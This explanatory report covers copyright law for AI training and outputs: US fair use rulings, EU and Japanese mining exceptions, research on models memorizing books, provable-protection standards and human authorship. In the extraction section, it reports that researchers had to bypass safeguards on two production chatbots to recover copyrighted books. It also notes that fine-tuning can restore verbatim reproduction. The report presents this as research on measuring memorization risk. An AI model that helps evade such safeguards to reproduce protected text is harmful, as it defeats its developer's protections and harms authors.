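Copying harms the market most clearly when people use the copier's product instead of the original. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched. This evidence distinguishes the case from *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a Third Circuit decision on which ROSS relied heavily. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* explains that in April 2026 the court found likely fair use by a website that published copyrighted building standards that governments had written into law. Sterne Kessler points out that the owner of those standards had failed to prove that the website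 took its customers. In the transcript released by the Third Circuit (2026), ROSS's lawyer had barely begun to describe the company's training when Judge Restrepo asked him to turn to the fourth factor, market effect.

Neither group of California authors could show a substitute of that kind. The *Bartz* authors alleged no infringing outputs. In *Kadrey*, experts using prompts designed to extract memorized text could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

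Judge Chhabria thought authors could win on another theory, which he called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce enormous numbers of new books. Even if none copies a protected sentence, together they may take readers from human authors. Suppose readers buy 10,000 lighthouse mysteries a year, spread evenly over ten authors with one title each. If people use AI to publish ninety more titles with the same appeal and total sales stay flat, each original author's sales fall from 1,000 to 100.

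The effect would vary by genre and author. Chhabria expected lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson to lose their readers, but not Robert Caro's. He also suggested that a flood of AI-written novels could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

The judge was interested in the dilution theory, but the plaintiffs lost on it. They had hardly mentioned dilution in their arguments and offered no evidence that it was happening or likely to happen. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and its expert found no sign that releasing Llama had reduced sales of the plaintiffs' books. The judge made clear that a better record could produce the opposite result.

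Judge Alsup had rejected essentially the same theory two days earlier. He assumed that AI would lead to a huge increase in competing books, but compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren are taught to write well. In his view, copyright protects authors from copying but not from competition. Chhabria answered that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless books in very little time.

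Chhabria is right about the difference in scale. But Alsup's reading of copyright is more conventional, because the law has never given authors a claim against new books that take nothing protected from theirs. Dilution is also difficult to attribute to unlicensed copying. If a model trained entirely on licensed and public-domain books would flood the market just as badly, the copying did not cause the loss. An author would need evidence of how much the copied books improved the model's ability to write competing ones, which is expensive to produce because it may mean training comparable models with and without those books.

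Market dilution is a risk for the synthetic-data route even if no output infringes. Text that the developer keeps in-house doesn't draw readers away from anyone's work. But if the second model becomes a popular tool for writing novels, writers whose works were used to train the first model could argue that this training made the tool possible.

### Does a lost license fee count as harm?

An author could also claim to have lost the fee that the developer would have paid for permission to train. Developers object that this reasoning is circular, because they owe a fee only if the training is not fair use. Counting the missing fee as evidence against fair use therefore assumes that the training is not fair use. By the same reasoning, a critic who quotes a novel in a review would harm the market for licensing quotations to critics.

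Both California judges agreed with the developers that lost licensing fees for training don't count as market harm. Judge Chhabria reasoned that the copyright holder loses some theoretical licensing fee in every fair use case. Judge Alsup held that even if a market for training licenses developed, the Copyright Act would not entitle authors to exploit it.

The Third Circuit did count the licensing market. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the market for headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on headnotes. The court reasoned that the lack of licenses to other companies did not prove there was no market.

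Mills describes the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That goes further than the court's summary of its holding, which rests on ROSS's aim to compete directly and its use of the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS would have had a weak case on market harm even without the lost licenses, because it was taking Westlaw subscribers.

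Courts have a partial answer to the circularity problem. In the 1994 *Texaco* appeal, which concerned a company's photocopying of journal articles, the court counted only losses in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". A working system for selling photocopying licenses existed by then, so the court counted the publishers' lost fees. This limit excludes purely imaginary markets, but it makes fair use depend partly on what other companies choose to pay for. If enough developers buy licenses as a precaution, their contracts become evidence that other developers should have bought licenses too.

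Judge Alsup's answer also has a weakness. He treated the licensing market as irrelevant because authors have no right to control a fair use of this kind, so his finding about the purpose of the use largely determined his finding on market harm. The fourth factor then adds little in exactly the cases where a use is transformative and a real market for it exists.

A useful test may be whether the copying replaces something the owner sells. A publisher that offers AI developers a cleaned, machine-readable edition of its biology textbooks loses a sale when a developer scans the printed version instead. The loss is much more speculative for a novelist whose out-of-print book has never been offered for training. Book publishers such as HarperCollins have begun to sell training licenses, so the first situation is becoming more common. A court that follows the Third Circuit would probably count those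 sales against a developer's fair use defense, whereas one that follows the California judges would not.

### How far *ROSS* reaches

The Third Circuit said that it was not deciding a case about generative AI and observed that ROSS's system "cannot generate original expression" (quoted in Mills). Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists further differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the headnotes were less creative than most books, and ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from.

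Lawyers nonetheless expect plaintiffs to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Rights holders see the decision as a warning. Nine days after it, Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance published an article titled *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

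The facts of *ROSS* should worry some developers of synthetic data. LegalEase reworded protected headnotes into questions and answers, which were then used to train another system. A developer could easily produce the same memos by telling one model to turn each headnote into a question, and then train a second model on them. The second model would show users nothing infringing, but ROSS lost even though its product didn't either. Having a contractor do the copying did not help ROSS, because it did not dispute on appeal that LegalEase's actions counted as its own.

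A developer can stay further from these facts by prompting the first model with topics instead of source passages, discarding near copies, and making the second model general-purpose. Its choice of product matters too. Suppose it trains on the biology textbook and sells a biology tutor to the same schools, while the textbook's publisher is training its own tutor. The developer's tutor would write new explanations, which ROSS's product could not do, but the publisher could still argue that the developer copied its textbook to compete for its customers. A novelist would have a much harder time making that argument against the maker of a general assistant.

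### The Copyright Office, the Justice Department and the OpenAI suits

The US Copyright Office released a "pre-publication" version of its report on training in May 2025, shortly before the California rulings. The report concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not. In its view, the strongest case for fair use is noncommercial research whose outputs do not reproduce the source works, and the weakest is a company copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content when it could reasonably have obtained licenses.

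Most commercial developers fall between those descriptions. The Office expected that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative. It counted measures that prevent infringing outputs in a developer's favor, and knowing use of pirated material against it, though not decisively. A developer that buys its books and removes near copies would do well on both counts. If it sells a model that writes novels, though, the Office's concerns about the market would apply.

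The Copyright Office supported the two market arguments that developers dislike most, lost license fees and market dilution. It said that lost fees count where licenses are available or likely to become available, but not where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, because then there is no market to harm. It also endorsed dilution, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Citing that admission, critics mainly object that the Office was proposing new law while claiming to describe existing law. The report does not bind courts, and Judge Alsup later rejected both arguments, while Judge Chhabria accepted only dilution.

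In the *ROSS* appeal, ROSS pointed the court to a 2026 Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's fair use defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Courts may consider the government's view of a private lawsuit but don't have to follow it, and ROSS lost.

The next important US ruling may come from the suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The Authors Guild and a group of novelists sued in September 2023, and the *New York Times* followed that December. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, an Authors Alliance article, reports that the combined cases were still pending in November 2026. Neither the California rulings nor *ROSS* binds the New York court. The *Times* also alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles word for word. If so,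 OpenAI lacks the fact on which Judge Alsup relied most, that the model gave users no protected text. OpenAI could therefore lose without the ruling casting much doubt on a developer whose models give out no protected text.

### The European Union

The EU has no general fair use defense. Its 2019 copyright directive instead contains exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception for research organizations does not cover commercial developers, who have to rely on Article 4. That article lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for mining, unless the owner has reserved that right.

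This reservation is usually called an opt-out. For works that are publicly available online, the owner must opt out in an appropriate way, such as with a machine-readable notice. For other works, the directive's explanatory text allows a contract term or a unilateral declaration. Publishers have started to print such declarations in books. Penguin Random House announced in 2024 that it would add one to its copyright pages. Someone who buys a 2025 paperback in Paris may therefore have lawful access to the book but not permission to mine it. A used copy from 1995 probably contains no opt-out. A developer building a library of used books in Europe would need to record each edition's copyright page and watch for reservations that owners make elsewhere.

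Article 4 does not clearly cover scanning a printed book, because the directive defines mining as analysis of text that is already digital. Developers may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. Checking for near copies is itself automated analysis, so they can argue for keeping the scans longer. The exception permits copying and extraction for analysis, but not publishing text that reproduces a source work.

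The EU's AI Act supports the view that Article 4 applies to training, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, a nonprofit that had downloaded a photographer's image while compiling a dataset for AI training. The photo agency's website had prohibited automated use, but in ordinary language that the court did not consider machine-readable by the standards of 2021. A month earlier, in a suit against OpenAI by GEMA, the German music rights society, a Munich court held that the exception covers copying for analysis but does not extend to song lyrics that a model has memorized.

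In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 whether training a chatbot involves reproducing the works it learns from and, if it does, whether Article 4 permits that. Like Company, a news publisher, had sued after Google's chatbot summarized one of its articles. The Court of Justice's interpretation of the directive binds national courts throughout the EU.

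The European approach gives a developer more certainty about books whose rightsholders haven't opted out, because nobody has to prove that training is transformative or estimate its effect on the market. But a valid opt-out removes the exception completely, so a developer that wants that book needs a license, however harmless its use might be.

### Japan

Japan's exception is broader. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work, to the extent necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments it expresses or letting others enjoy them, and it lists data analysis as an example. The exception covers commercial developers and gives copyright owners no opt-out. Processing the lighthouse novel to learn statistical patterns generally does not count as enjoyment, unlike reading it for pleasure.

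The limits of Article 30-4 matter for synthetic data. According to 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the article does not apply if a developer trains a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, because one of the developer's purposes is then to let people enjoy those works, even if it has other purposes too. A first model that learns English from 100,000 books should be safe on this point, but one that the developer deliberately tunes to write close versions of the biology textbook probably would not be.

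The exception also excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. The agency's example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, so the exception would not cover a developer that copied such a database of biology articles without paying. This limit resembles the licensing-market argument in *ROSS* but is narrower, because the owner has to show that it has a product meant for analysis, not just that it hopes to charge for training.

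A developer could try to use the Japanese rule by scanning and training in Japan. US copyright law generally does not reach copying done entirely abroad, though it would apply to any infringing text the developer later distributed in the United States. EU law is harder to avoid because, according to a recital in the AI Act, the duty to respect opt-outs applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU legislation but do not create obligations themselves, so it is uncertain how far that duty extends to a model trained lawfully in Japan.

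## When does a model's output copy a work it learned from?

A developer that wins on fair use for training can still be held liable for the model's outputs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on a book is an infringing derivative work of that book. But a New York court refused twice in 2025 to dismiss claims that particular OpenAI outputs were too similar to the plaintiffs' works. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites all three rulings. A developer therefore has to consider outputs individually, and the risk that one is a copy depends heavily on what the model has memorized.

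### Why models memorize some passages

Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorizes one passage and not another, but repetition clearly matters. If a sentence appears hundreds of times in training, because websites quote it or the dataset contains many copies of the book, each appearance adjusts the model's weights slightly, and the adjustments add up. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that seven large models from several companies had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both parts contain famous lines that are widely quoted online.

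Larger models generally memorize more because they have more weights in which to store text. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 memorized far more of the books the researchers compared than the 8-billion-weight version did. Newer Llama models also usually memorized more than older ones of similar size, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter too.

Unusual text is harder to predict without memorizing it. A model can predict "the keeper climbed the stairs" from thousands of other stories, so it doesn't have to store that sentence. But if the murderer in the lighthouse novel leaves a nonsense rhyme at each crime scene, the model can't predict the rhyme from general knowledge of English and can only get it right by storing it. Vitaly Feldman argued in a 2020 theoretical paper that a learning system may need to memorize unusual examples to perform well. A single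 appearance is often not enough for a model to memorize a text, so the text most likely to be memorized is both distinctive and widely repeated, like a rhyme that fans quote online.

A developer can reduce how much a model repeats its training text by removing duplicates before training. In a collection of 100,000 purchased books, the developer would have to look for second editions, anthologies and long quotations as well as identical copies.

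### Measuring the chance of a copy

The standard test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50, about 38 words. The simplest version checks only the continuation the model produces when it always picks the most likely token. In ordinary use, software picks somewhat randomly among the likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce a copy one time and new text the next. A better test therefore measures how often the copy would appear.

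That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model has got all the earlier ones right:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, the chance of the whole passage is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 0.90 per token it is 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.50, which would still be a confident guess for a word in a novel, it is about one in a quadrillion. A model is therefore likely to reproduce a long passage only if it is nearly certain of almost every token. (Real probabilities vary from token to token, so the "average" here is the geometric mean, the single figure that would give the same product.)

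Repeated sampling raises the risk of producing a copy. If one attempt has probability P of producing the copy, the chance that none of n independent attempts produces it is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for n gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one copy.

| Average probability per token | Chance of the 50-token passage | Samples for a 50% chance of a copy | Samples for a 95% chance |
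|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 2 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 135 | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Cooper and colleagues used 0.1%, the figure in the last row, as their minimum for counting a passage as memorized. A person chatting with a model would rarely ask the same thing 3,000 times, but a developer producing a synthetic corpus may generate millions of texts.

These figures assume that the prompt contains the 50 tokens before the passage. If a developer gives the model only a topic, the model would first have to generate those tokens itself. Suppose that one in 10,000 generated crime stories does so, and that the model then has a 36% chance of continuing with the memorized passage. Any one story would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance of containing the copy, but a corpus of ten million stories would still contain about 360 copies. The developer therefore needs a filter even if its model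 rarely reproduces memorized text.

### How much of a book can come out?

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each step they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce another 50-token passage. They then measured how much of the book lay within passages whose probability met a given threshold.

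The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | Share of book at 1% probability or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
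| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the books were like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average for a whole library can therefore hide a few books that the model has memorized almost completely. Memorization of the same book also varied between models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size.

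A low figure can also result from a short prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Longer prompts revealed much less in some other books.

Someone reproducing a book in 38-word pieces would need to supply the text between them, but the researchers also had Llama 3.1 70B generate the whole of the first Harry Potter book from only its opening words. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting.

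Commercial chatbots have safeguards that are meant to prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 and recovered these shares of the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share recovered, nearly word for word | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
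| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. The measure counted only stretches of at least 100 closely matching words, and the longest, from Gemini, was 9,070 words. Claude also produced almost all of *1984*. The researchers couldn't extract anything from a novel published after the models were trained, which is what we would expect if the other results came from memorization.

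These results don't describe a typical book. The researchers mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A developer generating synthetic text on its own computers has less protection than these chatbots' users, because nothing filters the model's output before it enters the corpus unless the developer builds a filter. A model may also have memorized books even if it doesn't reproduce them when prompted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, can restore its ability to reproduce copyrighted books word for word. A developer that fine-tunes its first model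 to write better stories should therefore test it again afterwards.

### Copies that don't match word for word

A test for exact matches is too narrow, even as a test of memorization. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that could be turned into the original by inserting, deleting or replacing a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text, but a 36% chance of producing one of three exact or nearly exact versions. For some passages, counting near matches raised the extraction risk from no measurable risk to more than 85%.

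Copyright law covers these near copies and many looser ones. Changing the detective's name throughout a page of the lighthouse novel would keep an exact-match test from flagging the sentences that contain it, but would not defeat an infringement claim. A paraphrase that reworks a textbook chapter sentence by sentence but keeps its examples and their order may also pass the test and still infringe.

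Plots are harder to judge. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), a federal appeals court compared a play and a film about feuding Jewish and Irish families whose children marry. It found no infringement, because the two works shared little beyond that premise and some stock characters. The court explained that a plot can be described at many levels of generality, and that once the description is general enough, it is an idea that anyone may use. Nobody can state in advance how general that is. The lighthouse novel's whole sequence of clues, false suspects and revelations is probably specific enough to be protected.

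Copyright can protect a distinctive character separately from the work it appears in. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), an appeals court extended this protection to the Batmobile because it had kept recognizable traits through many changes of design. An otherwise new story written by the first model could therefore infringe if it included a famous detective from one of the source novels.

Question-and-answer data carries a less obvious risk. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), an appeals court ruled against the publisher of a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that it had copied only facts, but the court answered that the show's writers had invented them. A developer whose model writes thousands of questions about who did what in the lighthouse novel is making something quite similar to that quiz book. Questions about photosynthesis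 don't raise this problem, because they cover facts that no author invented.

*CopyBench* (2024) tries to measure this broader kind of copying. It gives models prompts based on popular copyrighted fiction and checks the output for near-identical text and, when the prompt asks for an original story, for shared events and characters. Between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, literal copying rose from 0.2% to 10.5% and non-literal copying rose from 2.3% to 6.9%. A test for matching text alone would have missed most of the smaller model's copying. However, these rates measure similarity, and a court might consider some of the shared events too general to protect.

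When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, none of its output met their standard for near-verbatim text, but the model wrote a version of the opening confrontation in which the same named knight faces the same pale attackers as in the book. The researchers looked at such passages only briefly and warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

In a 2025 New York ruling, Judge Sidney Stein found that a jury could consider a detailed ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, but it is relevant to any developer planning to fill its corpus with plot summaries. Summaries are easy to generate and useful for training, and a word-matching filter will usually pass them.

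### Matches that don't show copying

A filter can also reject text that copies nothing protected. Many biology books must contain something close to "plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar and oxygen". Copyright does not protect that fact, nor does it protect titles, short phrases or the stock elements of a genre, such as a storm, a power cut and a missing keeper in a lighthouse mystery.

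A model may also have learned the matching text from a source other than the book. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi-4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, against Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce text in only four small parts of the book. Two of these contained lines that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi-4 had very likely learned from other sources. A developer checking synthetic text against its library needs to identify who wrote the matching words, as well as which book contains them.

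The length of a match helps to separate copying from coincidence. Five matching tokens prove almost nothing, but coincidence is not a believable explanation when a model writes 50 distinctive tokens that match a source work. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after the model's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the model had a chance of roughly one in ten quadrillion of generating even the likeliest of about 62,000 passages.

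In US law, someone who independently creates the same text as an earlier author does not infringe. This defense is of limited use to a developer that trained its model on the earlier author's book. In 1976, a court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine". Harrison had known the earlier song, and the court concluded that he had copied it subconsciously, though not deliberately. A developer with purchase and scanning records is in a worse position than Harrison, because those records show that it had the book.

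European law also separates facts from wording. In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, gave the court a non-binding opinion in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about chatbot answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in his view, an answer that closely follows an article's phrasing can breach the publisher's rights, but the facts in the article remain free to use.

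### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model's weights count as a copy of a book it has memorized, the model could infringe copyright before it generates any output. In November 2025, two European courts ruled within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions on whether weights count as such a copy.

The Munich case concerned song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA, the music rights society, showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics when asked simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this storage was a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the reproduction in ChatGPT's answers. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before a higher court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v.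 OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Farmaki (2025) explains that Getty had dropped its main copyright claims before the judgment because it could not show that the copying for training had happened in the UK, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced infringing images. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy.

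Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be something intangible, such as a model, but she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store or reproduce them. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty argues on appeal that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. That argument would matter a great deal to this route, because it could make a model infringing because of how the developer trained it, even if the model had memorized nothing. The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

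The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. In the Munich case, ChatGPT readily produced the lyrics, while the London court made no finding that Stable Diffusion had stored the photographs at issue. The courts also applied different laws. Getty might have done better in London if the model had memorized its pictures, and GEMA's case would have been much weaker if ChatGPT had been unable to reproduce the songs.

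*Like Company v. Google* may not settle whether a trained model contains copies under EU law. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court to reject the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). If the judges follow his advice, they need not decide the issue.

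US courts have rejected the theory that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. They have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a particular book is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy only where someone can extract the work straightforwardly, though they find that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but he had no clients when the article appeared.

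Under a functional test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably be a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. That could be expensive for Meta, since each download of the model might count as distributing another copy of Harry Potter. A developer that never releases its first model avoids that problem, but it would still possess a copy and have to defend it as fair use. If that defense failed, a US court could order the model destroyed as an infringing copy, possibly before the developer had finished using it to generate the corpus.

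### Near access-freeness

Instead of searching for copies after generation, a developer could try to build a model that is provably unlikely to make them. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proposes a standard for this called near access-freeness. It compares the developer's model with a hypothetical "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. For every protected work C and every possible output y to a prompt x, it requires that

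p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

The left side is the chance that the developer's model produces the output, and safe_C is the model trained without C. The number k limits how much more likely the developer's model can be than safe_C to produce that output. If k is 0, the developer's model cannot be more likely than safe_C to produce any output. If k is 10, it can be up to 1,024 times as likely.

Suppose the safe model has a one in a quadrillion chance of writing a particular paragraph from the lighthouse novel. With k at 10, the developer's model may have at most about a one in a trillion chance. The standard sets no meaningful limit on a common sentence that the safe model writes 1% of the time, which makes sense because a match there is probably innocent. The standard also covers paraphrases, because if it holds for every output, it holds for the total chance of producing any output that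 a court would find too similar.

One way to meet the standard is to divide the books into two halves, train a model on each, and combine the models. As long as no work appears in both halves, at least one model has never seen it. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output, then scales the results up so that they add to 100%. Here is a simplified example in which only three sentences can come next:

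| Next sentence | Model that saw the novel | Model that did not | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novel's own sentence | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "The lamp went out." | 30% | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| "The door was locked." | 10% | 50% | 10% | 25% |

The lower figures add up to 40%, so scaling them to total 100% multiplies each by 2.5. No output can therefore be more than 2.5 times as likely as it is under the model trained without the novel, so k is about 1.3. The more the two models' probabilities differ, the larger k becomes and the weaker the guarantee.

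The method is hard to apply in practice because the developer has to train two models, each on half the books, and a popular book in one half may be quoted in the other. Combining the models is also much harder over whole documents than over three sentences, because the number of possible documents is enormous.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let people copy a work word for word. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so it can fail when someone uses many. Suppose k is 1, which looks strict, and a user asks for the lighthouse novel one token at a time. If the safe model would give each correct token a 50% chance, the developer's model may give it 100%. Fifty prompts could then produce a fifty-token passage with certainty, even though the safe model had only a one in a quadrillion chance of producing it. The guarantee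 can also fail for a single prompt that draws on unprotected ideas from the work.

Even a valid guarantee would not decide a lawsuit. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) warns that a low average rate of similar outputs doesn't show that a particular output is non-infringing. If a novelist produces a page of the corpus that closely follows the lighthouse novel, a court will compare those two texts. The rarity of such pages doesn't affect that comparison, though it might help the developer argue fair use.

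*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proposes a replacement that accounts for the user's behavior. If the user would be unlikely to copy a protected work in a hypothetical "clean room", using a model that has never seen the work, then the risk of copying must also be low with the real model. The guarantee does not cover users who would probably have copied the work anyway, for example by pasting it into the prompt.

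A developer can meet this newer standard with differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that no single item in the dataset has much influence on the finished model. The proof holds only if no protected expression appears in more than one item, so the developer again has to find the duplicates. The noise also tends to make models worse, which is a serious drawback when the first model is used only to write good training text.

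The distinction between users still helps a developer that cannot afford any of this, because on this route the developer is the user and writes all the prompts. It is another reason to prompt with topics instead of source pages, since a light rewrite of a pasted page would be a near copy even if the model had never been trained on the book.

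## Who owns what a model produces, and who may train on it?

Under current US law, a model's outputs usually have no owner, and writing all the prompts does not make the developer their owner. If the outputs came from another company's model, a contract may still forbid the developer to train on them.

### The human-authorship rule

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and in 2019 applied to register the copyright in a picture it had made. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Judge Millett wrote that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author a work "in the first instance".

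The Act does not define "author", so the court inferred the meaning from the Act's other provisions. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow, widower and children can inherit certain rights, and authors transfer ownership by signing a document. The court accepted that none of these provisions is decisive, since a childless person can be an author, but concluded that together they make sense only if authors are human. It also noted that the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act.

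Thaler argued that he owned the picture as an employer owns what its staff write. The trial court answered that the rule on employees only determines who owns an existing copyright, and the picture had none. His more promising argument was that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine. The appeals court did not consider it because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office.

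A developer that trained its own first model might want to revive that argument. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Morgan Lewis (2026) points out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* that the Court can still consider human authorship in a later case.

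### Why a prompt is not enough

The second part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. The Office reasons, in a passage quoted in Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*, that prompts work as instructions conveying ideas, which copyright does not protect. A model may add things the user never asked for, leave out things the user requested, and respond differently to the same prompt each time.

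Suppose the developer asks its first model twice for an explanation of photosynthesis aimed at fifteen-year-olds. One answer compares a leaf to a kitchen and the other to a solar panel. The developer chose the subject and the audience, but not the comparisons or the sentences. According to an article by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Copyright Office has likened a person in this position to a customer giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and such a customer does not become the author of the painting.

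Jason Allen is testing how far that reasoning goes. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He said he had entered at least 624 prompts. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the underlying Midjourney image from his claim, but he refused and sued.

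The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in that case, argues that effort is irrelevant. Allen supplied ideas and picked his favorite result, and the Office contends that a person cannot become an author by adopting expression that a machine produced. The Office also denies being hostile to AI and says it has registered thousands of works made with AI. The case was still pending in federal court in Colorado on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

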